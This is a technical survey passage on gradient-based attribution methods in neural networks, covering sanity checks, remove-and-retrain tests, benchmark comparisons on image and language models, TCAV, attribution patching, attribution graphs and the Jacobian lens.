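|---|---|---|
| Describes only tiny changes | Gradient, gradient times input | None, since the user chooses the size of the change |
| Varies sharply between nearby inputs | Any that use the gradient at a single point | Much less, if the changes are large |
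| Loses the class in the backward pass | Guided backpropagation, positive-only LRP | None |
| Depends on functions added to every logit | Any that explain a single logit | Any that explain a single logit |
| Depends on a baseline | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | Occlusion, LIME, SHAP, RISE |
| Has no guarantee about local behaviour | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
| Credits features unrelated to the target | Gradient, integrated gradients | LIME, SHAP |

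People can also deliberately construct models with misleading explanations, and this affects both gradient-based and model-agnostic methods.

The last row of the table comes from *Explainable AI needs formalization*, which reviews work on suppressor variables, features that have no statistical relationship with the target but still help a model predict it. Suppose one sensor records a patient's heartbeat plus electrical noise, and a second records only the noise. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first. All four methods in that row then give the second sensor a score, although its readings alone contain no information about the heart. The scores correctly show that the model uses the second sensor, but it would be a mistake to conclude from them that electrical noise is a sign of heart disease.

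## How do gradient attributions perform in tests?

Attributions are hard to test because the right answer is rarely known. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who knew which features mattered to a network would not need to estimate their importance. Even working through a small network by hand does not settle which attribution is right. For the excess network at (1, 1), integrated gradients gives each input 0.5 and occlusion gives each input 0, and both describe something true about the network.

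Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly. They scramble the network's weights and see whether the attribution map changes, delete the pixels that the map marks as important, or check whether the map covers the object in the photograph. Sometimes they train a network to rely on a cue they planted, so they know at least part of what the map should show.

### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. After each step, they compared the new map with the original. In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. This network memorised the shuffled labels with more than 95% accuracy but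 did no better than chance on new images. If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should look very different for this network and for one trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a hidden layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight in the network was random. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. This fits Nie and colleagues' proof that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image.

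For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the scores when they compared the maps. The maps from the scrambled network still resembled the originals when they ignored the signs, and one could still make out a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers.

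A small example shows how both results can be correct. An image has 100 pixels, of which 80 are black, coded as 0, and 20 are bright. Gradient times input gives the black pixels a score of 0 for every network. The same 80 pixels therefore score lowest in absolute value for any two networks, and the rank correlation between their absolute maps will be about 0.98 even if their gradients are unrelated. With signs included, a bright pixel with a positive score in one map is equally likely to have a positive or negative score in the other, so the expected correlation is zero. People usually look at maps without signs, so they can easily mistake the shape of the input for an explanation of the network.

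*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the outcome also depends on the task. If a photograph shows a single object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so similar maps would not indicate a flaw in the method. The paper instead uses images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and compares a network trained to name the digit with one trained to name the shape. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave clearly different maps for a random network. Guided backpropagation therefore passed the modified test, and the paper finds no reason in such tests to prefer either method.

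The modified test shows that failing the 2018 test on one kind of image is weaker evidence against a method than it seemed. Passing the 2018 test is also weak evidence for a method, since one that drew a new random map for every network would pass. The modified test does not refute Nie and colleagues' proof, which concerns random networks and the choice of class.

### Deleting pixels and retraining

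A more direct test is to delete the pixels with the highest scores and see how much worse the network does. But a photograph with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail because of the holes rather than what they removed. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect with ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier that reaches 76.68% accuracy on the ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%.

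Their method, remove-and-retrain or ROAR, therefore works as follows.

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels in each image with the average colour, for example 10%, 30% or 90% of them.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each setting.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the more useful information the attribution had found.

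They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information. They deliberately ranked the features in the worst order, with the useless ones first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until 12 features were gone.

On ImageNet and two other photograph collections, the gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than choosing pixels at random. Although SmoothGrad averages 15 maps, it did worse than a single one. Two related methods, VarGrad and one that squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, did far better than random choice.

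However, ROAR tests a new network rather than the one the attribution explains. Suppose two sensors always give the same reading and the original network uses only the first. A perfect attribution would give all the credit to the first sensor, but after its removal the new network would learn to use the second. Accuracy would not fall, so the attribution would look worthless. Hooker and colleagues recognise this problem and remove different fractions of the features, so that a sudden drop in accuracy can reveal such duplicates.

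Another objection is that ROAR favours blurry maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards them. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), the researchers smoothed their own method's maps, and its ROAR result improved until it matched Grad-CAM's. A likely reason is that ROAR deletes whole patches when a map is blurry, but when a map is sharp it deletes scattered pixels that the network can guess from their neighbours. This would also explain why random deletion does so little damage. Integrated gradients may therefore do poorly on ROAR partly because its high scores are scattered.

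### Thirteen methods on eight networks

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published a broader comparison, which is the source of the image timings given earlier. They applied 13 methods to 8 image classifiers, using the same 1,000 photographs for each. One classifier was ResNet-50, and the other seven were transformers of different designs. Six methods used the gradient at the input, two used gradients at a hidden layer, three perturbed the input, and two were made for attention layers. Each method explained the class that the network predicted. The researchers discarded the signs of the scores and scaled every map to run from 0 to 1.

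One of their tests, the pointing game, checks whether the highest-scoring pixel is inside a rectangle drawn around the object. The rectangles cover 59% of the photograph on average, so a random point succeeds about 61% of the time. The table gives the success rates of the 11 methods that work on all eight networks.

| Method | Type | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | EfficientViT-B2 | Average over eight networks |
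|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Hidden-layer gradient | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| SmoothGrad | Input gradient | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| LIME | Perturbation | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| VarGrad | Input gradient | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Occlusion | Perturbation | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| GradientSHAP | Input gradient | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| RISE | Perturbation | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
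| Integrated gradients | Input gradient | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Hidden-layer gradient | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Saliency | Input gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Gradient times input | Input gradient | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Grad-CAM has the highest average but does worse than a random point on EfficientViT-B2. This network uses linear attention, which omits the usual softmax and needs less compute. Nishankar and colleagues found that the last-layer activations of the smaller EfficientViT-B1 vary much less from place to place than those of Swin, another transformer. They think this is why Grad-CAM's peak lands away from the object.

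A method's success on one network only weakly predicts its success on another. When the researchers ranked the methods separately for each network, the average correlation between rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was only 0.17. Much of the older evidence about attribution comes from convolutional networks, so it is a poor guide to how the methods perform on transformers.

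AttnLRP's published rules cover only one of the seven transformers, ViT-B/16. On that model, AttnLRP scored 0.83, well above integrated gradients (0.64) but below Grad-CAM and LIME.

The rectangles make all these methods look better than they are. When the researchers used the exact outline of the object and measured how much of a map's total weight fell inside it, no method averaged more than 60% on any network. A map with its weight spread evenly would score 18%, the average share of the photograph that the object covers. Grad-CAM's score on the transformer MaxViT-S fell from perfect to 60%, and its score on EfficientViT-B2 was 27%. Averaged over the eight networks, VarGrad put 50% of its weight on the object, Grad-CAM 49% and saliency 36%. This test covered only six methods, all based on gradients, so it does not show whether LIME or occlusion would do better.

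However, both localisation tests measure whether a map finds the object, which may not be what the network relies on. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map should highlight the water, and so would score poorly.

The study therefore also used faithfulness correlation, a standard score that compares attributions with the network's behaviour. It is the correlation, across random sets of pixels, between a set's total attribution and how far the class score falls when that set is covered. The average correlations were all between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57).

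The settings probably explain much of this. Each run covered 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the photograph, so the class score may hardly have moved. Each photograph also had only 20 runs. The correlation between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers typically differs from zero by about 0.23, and the scores for single photographs varied by 0.22 to 0.25, so they look like pure chance. Nishankar and colleagues reduced the number of runs from the software's default of 100 to save time, and they limit their conclusion to the settings they used.

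On a second faithfulness score, which covers pixels in steps of 448, Saliency had the highest average, at 0.14, although it was near the bottom in the pointing game. SmoothGrad's average was slightly below zero. The differences between methods narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055), so this order may be due to chance. Still, the result is a reason not to treat good localisation as a sign of faithfulness.

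The last quality test measured how much a map changes when the photograph changes very slightly. RISE had the best average rank, while LIME was significantly less stable, although both perturb the input. VarGrad's average sensitivity was about 0.6 on ResNet-50 and 73.5 on Swin, where a few extreme photographs probably dominate the average. Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, with a sensitivity of 0.09. However, its maps were nearly flat and it scored only 0.64 in the pointing game, so stability alone does not show that a map is a good explanation.

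The study does not show that either perturbation or gradient methods give better maps. The best methods of each type were almost equal in the pointing game, even though LIME takes about 70 times as long as SmoothGrad. With only eight networks, the statistical test could detect only large differences. It showed that SmoothGrad localised better than saliency and gradient times input, but found no significant difference between SmoothGrad and any perturbation method. The networks ranged from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so some apparent effects of design may be effects of size. Nobody rated the maps, and the averages could hide failures on particular kinds of photograph, such as those with small objects.

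### Comparisons on language models

Tests on language models usually remove tokens and measure how the model's prediction changes. Huang and Chan found a serious flaw in one common version, which keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score and replaces the embeddings of the others with zeros. An attribution gets a high sufficiency rating if the prediction stays close to the original. But a method that gives every token a high score keeps more of the text, which helps preserve the prediction whether or not the scores are right. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and got 0.132 for sufficiency, higher than the 0.087 for saliency, a real attribution method, which kept 21.

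Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the tokens on average. Squaring, for example, turns scores of 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.6, into 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.4. The tokens' ranking by score does not change. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and combine the results.

They tested nine sets of scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using five datasets of classification and writing tasks. The table averages the results for the two models. Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction changes when high-scoring tokens are removed. Higher is better in both columns.

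| Method | Type | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | Gradient and attention | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| DeepLIFT | Modified gradient | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Gradient times input | Gradient | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Saliency | Gradient | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Value Zeroing | Perturbation inside the model | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| ReAGent | Perturbation of the input | 0.44 | 0.63 |
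| Random scores | None | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Gradient methods do slightly better, but their lead varies by model and dataset. On one of the two models, saliency and gradient times input did slightly worse than random scores on comprehensiveness. They did clearly better on the other, but about two thirds of saliency's lead there came from a single dataset of yes/no questions. The limit on ReAGent's number of trials may also have lowered its scores. The paper that reports these tests also introduces Grad-ELLM, which leads on only one of the two measures. In general, the methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the text.

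Pramanik and colleagues report a much larger lead for their method, HETA, which combines second derivatives with masking. On a task that requires a model to connect distant words, HETA scored 10.3 for comprehensiveness with the model GPT-J, against 1.87 for integrated gradients and 1.68 for ReAGent. But they used the uncorrected scores, so we cannot tell how much of the lead comes from the number of tokens removed. The ranking of the other two methods depends on the model. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ReAGent scored 1.55 and integrated gradients 0.13.

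The HETA paper also includes a test with a known answer. Each of 2,000 texts joins a passage from a story to a science passage that contains the answer to a question, so a good attribution should favour the science passage. The test score is the attribution on important tokens in the science passage minus the attribution on important tokens in the story. HETA's attributions are never negative and are supposed to sum to 1, so its test score cannot be above 1, yet the paper reports scores between 4.25 and 5.10. The test is sound in principle, but these figures do not match the formula and can't be used to rank methods.

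Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, take a different approach to the problem of what a missing token should look like. They compare the probability of the model's answer given the full prompt with its probability when one token is unknown:

A = log [ P(answer | prompt) / P(answer | prompt with this token unknown) ]

To get the second probability, the method puts every vocabulary token in the empty place and averages the results, giving more weight to tokens that the model assigns a higher probability there. This avoids artificial blanks and needs no gradients, but it takes GPU hours for a single prompt. On most of four faithfulness measures, the method beat or came close to the best of gradient times input, GradientSHAP, LIME, occlusion and ReAGent. The comparison used only seven prompts and six models with fewer than 2 billion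 parameters, so it is stronger evidence that the method works than that it outperforms the others.

An attribution method can also do well in a removal test and still give an incomplete explanation. *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that removing the words integrated gradients ranked highest greatly reduced the accuracy of hate speech detectors. But the method had picked out openly toxic words and missed others that mattered because of their context. A moderator who relied on it might wrongly conclude that the model only checks for banned words.

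Some researchers compare attribution methods only by reading the attributions. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) prefers integrated gradients to SHAP and attention rollout for a small sentiment classifier because integrated gradients consistently highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". A person would choose these words too, but the classifier may rely on different cues. To test whether an attribution method can reveal an unexpected cue, researchers need a network that they know relies on one.

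### Planting a false cue

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a simple experiment of this kind. The experiment adds a marker to training images so that a network can use it as a shortcut. The trained network was right 98% of the time when the marker was present and 63% when it was not. On images with the marker, the highest-scoring pixel was on the marker in 96% of saliency maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps.

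A map might highlight a marker only because the marker is conspicuous, so this result may not be the success it appears to be. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and trained three groups of networks.

- In the first group's photographs, a pale watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful cue.
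- In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it said nothing about the animal.
- In the third, it never appeared.

The first group learned to use the watermark. Its AUROC (0.5 is chance) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative, while the second group's stayed at 0.89.

Clark and colleagues then applied five methods to all the networks: integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, deconvolution and two forms of LRP. In every group, the pixels under a watermark received about twice the average importance. The presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained 45 to 67% of the variation in importance. Whether the network had trained with an informative or an uninformative watermark explained at most 3%. An edge detector, which does not use the network at all, also responded more strongly to the watermarked area.

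A faithful map should give the watermark some importance for the third group. These networks had been trained without watermarks, but their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on photographs where watermarks were more common on dogs, so the watermark was evidently affecting them. The result for the second group is harder to justify. These networks may still have processed the watermark in order to ignore it, as with the noise sensor in the heartbeat example, but a user could not tell this from reliance on it.

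The researchers also reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones. The photographs looked the same and the networks learned equally well, but GradientSHAP and one form of LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. This is expected of methods that multiply by the input, because the pale watermark now had values closer to zero.

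The study did not test the plain gradient or Grad-CAM (the methods that passed the 2018 randomisation tests), or any perturbation method. It also discarded the signs of the scores, the step that made integrated gradients look insensitive in those tests. Its conclusion may therefore not apply to every kind of attribution, but it does show that a bright watermark on a heatmap is weak evidence that the network learned to rely on the watermark.

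Images without the marker provide better evidence, because they have nothing conspicuous at that spot for the map to highlight. In the textbook's experiment, Grad-CAM's peak was at the marker's usual position in 92% of these images, compared with 56% for saliency. This suggests that the network had learned to use that spot. But in Clark and colleagues' study, the five methods gave the empty area only about average importance, even for the networks that relied on the watermark.

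Gradient attributions can also fail to explain an error caused by a missing cue. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a patch that the researchers had added to the training images, and it often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM could not reveal the reason from a misclassified photograph, because the patch was not in it. The researchers found the cause by tracing the prediction back to the training images that had influenced it most.

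### Do attributions help people?

None of these tests involves the people who read the maps. A practical measure of understanding is whether someone who has seen a network's explanations can predict its answers to new inputs. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 1,150 participants in three realistic situations, one of which involved detecting a bias in the network. The attributions helped much more in some situations than in others, so a method that is useful for one purpose may be of little use for another.

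Asking people to rate maps is easier but shows less. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes a study in which 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated gradient maps for 20 images, with maps from three differently trained networks for each image. They rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. Such ratings can show which maps people find clear, but not whether their trust is justified. A guided backpropagation map might get high ratings because it is sharp and shows the object, even though it can look the same for a network with random weights.

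In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the case that matters most for finding faults, in which the user does not know what false cue to look for. They added cues to images, trained networks to rely on them, and checked whether explanations revealed them. The methods they tested were ineffective when the cue was unknown, especially when it was something like a blurred background rather than a visible object. A heatmap can highlight the background but cannot show that the blur is what matters, just as LIME's superpixels could not show why a sepia photograph was labelled "retro". Someone who already suspects the blur can test this by blurring other photographs and running the network again. Attributions also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a false cue when it did not.

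## What do gradients reveal when they are taken at hidden layers?

Taking gradients at a hidden layer combines Molnar's two reasons for special methods. A single backward pass, stopped at that layer, gives the rate at which the output changes with each unit when the others are held fixed, and takes no more computation than a saliency map. These rates can also differ between networks that no input gradient can distinguish. At (1, 1), the input gradient is (0, 0) in both the excess network and the shortfall network, but the rate for the first hidden unit is 1 in the excess network and 0 in the shortfall network.

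Hidden units usually have no names, so a list of their gradients explains little by itself. Researchers therefore combine the gradients with something easier to interpret, such as positions in a photograph, examples of a concept or the words in a model's vocabulary.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM explains a class logit y using the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer. *Relevance-CAM* (2021) gives the formula, in which A_k is the k-th feature map:

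α_k = average over all positions of ∂y/∂A_k

map = α_1 · A_1 + α_2 · A_2 + …

Suppose a layer has two feature maps with four positions each. The first map holds (4, 2, 0, 0) and has an average gradient of 0.5. The second holds (0, 3, 0, 1) and has an average gradient of −1. The sum of the maps, weighted by their average gradients, is (2, −2, 0, −1). Grad-CAM keeps only the positive part, so the heatmap highlights the first position.

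Some networks, including ResNet-50, end by averaging each feature map over its positions and taking a weighted sum of the averages. The gradient is then the same at every position of a feature map, so averaging it loses no information. Before the negative values are dropped, the values in Grad-CAM's map add up to the logit, apart from a constant. In other networks, the gradient can be positive on one side of a feature map and negative on the other. The average may then be close to zero, and the feature map disappears from the explanation even if it matters. This difference may partly explain why, in the tests described earlier, Grad-CAM located objects well on ResNet-50 but badly on one of the transformers.

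The resulting heatmap is coarse, because the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has only 7 by 7 positions for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. It also shows where the evidence is but not what it is. A bright patch on a zebra could mean that the network used the stripes, the legs or the grass behind them.

### TCAV

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method for directly measuring how much a concept, such as stripes, matters to an output, such as the "zebra" logit.

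1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations at one hidden layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is the direction of length 1 that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, compute the gradient of the logit at that layer and multiply it by v, unit by unit, adding the products. The sum is the directional derivative, the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move towards "striped".
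5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which this rate is positive.

The third step trains a linear probe, which shows only that the concept is available in the layer. The fourth step shows whether the output responds to the concept. It also takes little compute, because the gradient does not depend on the concept. A thousand zebra photographs require a thousand backward passes, and the same gradients can be reused to test any concept.

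Any set of photographs produces some direction, even if the photographs have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, with a different random set each time. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed "dotted" even though it had a high score for zebras.

The excess network shows why such a check is needed. Its hidden gradient is always (1, −1), so a concept direction of (0.8, 0.6) gives a rate of 0.2 for every input and a TCAV score of 1. A direction of (0.6, 0.8), only 16 degrees away, gives a rate of −0.2 and a score of 0. Even a small effect can give a score of 1, because the score depends only on the sign of each rate.

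Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. As expected, red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. The "female" concept was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the network on gender. Using only 30 pictures per concept, they also found that arms mattered more to "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with earlier feature visualisations that showed an arm holding the weight.

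"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tested TCAV on a problem with an approximately known answer. It trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, using a different share of wrong captions for each network. A network's accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much it relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores followed this accuracy closely. Fifty people then looked at integrated gradients and SmoothGrad saliency maps for two of the networks. They identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The comparison is slightly unfair to saliency maps, because people had to interpret them by eye while TCAV returned a number for each concept.

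In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, TCAV found that predictions of the mildest grade were sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up. This matched a real fault, since the network often mistook mild cases for moderate ones.

TCAV can handle a property such as "sepia", which no heatmap can express, but someone has to suspect the property first and find examples of it. The direction learned from those examples may also reflect whatever else they share. When Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, pinstripes came first, presumably because the CEO photographs contained suits.

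### From activation patching to attribution patching

TCAV examines a whole layer at once. To find out which individual components produce a behaviour, researchers often use activation patching, the method from the Eiffel Tower example, which replaces one activation with its value from a run on another prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of a component n as

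effect(n) = L(clean prompt, with n taken from the other prompt) − L(clean prompt)

where L is a measure of the behaviour, such as the negative log probability of the right answer. Each component needs its own forward pass. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. If each pass took a tenth of a second, testing them all one after another would take more than eight years.

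Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates the same effect with a gradient:

estimate(n) = (n on the other prompt − n on the clean prompt) · ∂L/∂n

One forward pass on each prompt supplies the two values of every component, and one backward pass on the clean prompt supplies every gradient.

In the excess network, let the clean input be (0.3, 0.4) and the other input (1, 1). The hidden values are (0.7, 0) and (2, 1), and the gradient of the output with respect to them is (1, −1). Multiplying each unit's change by its gradient gives estimated effects of 1.3 for the first unit and −1 for the second. Both are exact because the output is a linear function of the hidden values. At the inputs, the gradient overstated the effect of a large change. Gradient estimates often work better at late layers because fewer non-linear steps remain before the output.

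Attribution patching can miss a component altogether, as it does in the shortfall network. At the input (1, 1), the network's first hidden unit has a value of 2 and a gradient of 0, so attribution patching predicts that replacing the 2 with any other value will leave the output unchanged. But replacing it with 0.7 lowers the output by 0.3.

Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of such misses in language models. One is saturated attention. When a token divides its attention between two others, the weight on each depends on the difference between their scores. At a difference of 8, the weight on the higher-scoring token is 0.9997 and its slope is 0.0003. If patching changes the difference to −2, the gradient estimate of the fall in that weight is about 0.003, but the actual fall is 0.88. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each patched component and using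 the gradient only for the computation that follows.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true value. To reduce this error, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Of three badly missed neurons that this recovered, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as expected if cancellation had caused the misses.

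The method with both repairs is called AtP\*. The table shows the computation needed to estimate the effects of all components on one pair of prompts.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | One per component, plus one for each prompt | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| With the attention repair | Equivalent of fewer than 4 | 1 |
| AtP\* | Equivalent of fewer than 4 | 1, plus one per layer |

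In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than the alternatives, such as patching random groups of components. AtP\* generally improved on it, but the improvement did not always justify the extra backward passes, particularly when the researchers averaged over many pairs of prompts.

Kramár and colleagues check the components with the highest estimates using real activation patching. This catches false alarms but not misses, so they also patch random subsets of the remaining components to put an upper limit on the size of any effect they overlooked. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. It also needs two forward passes and one backward pass, and its estimates agree more closely with activation patching.

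### Attribution graphs and a cutoff

The components can also be learned features, such as those of a sparse autoencoder. An attribution graph connects features in different layers, and each connection is a gradient that measures how strongly one feature affects another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic used such graphs to form hypotheses about the intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then tested them by perturbing the model.

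Li showed in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (November 2026) that these graphs can go wrong because they assume a fixed set of active features. Suppose a top-k autoencoder keeps the two features with the highest scores, and the scores are 5, 3 and 2.9. If an intervention at an earlier layer lowers the second score by 0.2, the graph predicts that the second feature will fall from 3 to 2.8. In fact, the third feature now has a higher score than the second, so the second falls to 0 and the third rises from 0 to 2.9.

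Li removed single features in small Pythia models and observed the features one layer later. Across five public pairs of autoencoders, this changed which features the later autoencoder selected in 74 to 89% of cases. The features that entered or left the selection accounted for most of the total change. On one pair, the ordinary graph's median error was 0.739, on a scale where 0 is perfect and predicting no change scores 1. When Li added the predicted changes to all the scores and then selected the top features again, the error fell to 0.121. On an autoencoder pair that keeps every positive score, the ordinary graph's error was 0.075, so most of the error comes from the cutoff for selecting top features, not from the gradient.

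Although the corrected graph predicts features better, it predicted the model's output worse in Li's test on subject-verb agreement. Its average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change at all. The features that enter and leave seem to describe a larger change than the one in the model, and the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct cancels the excess. Much of the turnover may therefore reflect how the autoencoder divides up the activations.

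The gradient also did not save time here. For 48 interventions at one position, rerunning the block between the two layers took 2.93 milliseconds on a GPU, while the corrected graph took 10.3 milliseconds. Li tested only models with at most 160 million parameters, so the results do not show how fragile graphs of large models are.

### The Jacobian lens

All the methods so far explain a particular output. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, instead uses gradients to translate an activation into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a refinement of an older tool called the logit lens.

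At each token position, a transformer carries a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model normalises this vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same normalisation and multiplication to the residual stream at an earlier layer. This works if earlier layers store a concept in the same direction as the final layer does, but they may not.

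Suppose the two numbers in a network's final layer are the scores for "cat" and "dog", in that order, and the layers between the middle layer and the final one swap the two numbers. A middle activation of (3, 0) then stands for "dog", but the logit lens ranks "cat" first because it skips the swap. The Jacobian from the middle layer to the final one includes the swap, so multiplying it by (3, 0) gives (0, 3), which correctly ranks "dog" first.

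In a real model the Jacobian changes with the prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average it:

J_ℓ = average over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t of [∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)]

Here h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final(t′) is the final one at the same or a later position. They averaged over 1,000 prompts similar to the model's training text. The result is one matrix per layer, and the readout is

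lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

Sorting the tokens by score gives a list of those that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens.

Averaging over many texts keeps an activation's general effect on the output and removes most of what is specific to one text. For example, in a prompt that asks how many legs a spider has, strengthening the activation for "spider" makes the answer "8" more likely, but in most other texts it makes the word "spider" more likely. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this, in which the lens approximates an expectation over future outputs, with a bias that depends on how non-linear the model is.

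Computing a full Jacobian generally takes much more computation than computing a single gradient, so fitting the lens requires one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream for each prompt. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 prompts, that is about 4 million backward passes. The lens needs fitting only once per model, and each later readout takes little more than a matrix multiplication. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis of the computation needed to run the lens, found that monitoring a small set of words while a model writes adds almost no computation.

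### Swapping an unspoken step

A list of plausible words could reflect only associations with the prompt. To test whether the model uses the concepts in the list, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another in its activations. Each token has a direction at each layer, given by a row of W_U · J_ℓ. To swap two concepts, they measured how much of each token's direction an activation contained, swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

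For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the internal "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In a rhyming couplet, the lens showed the planned rhyme "fight" at the start of the second line. Replacing it with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also influenced the word before it.

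The researchers repeated this on 50 factual questions with a known intermediate step, replacing that step with a randomly chosen one from the same category. The swap made the answer that fit the replacement the most likely one in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

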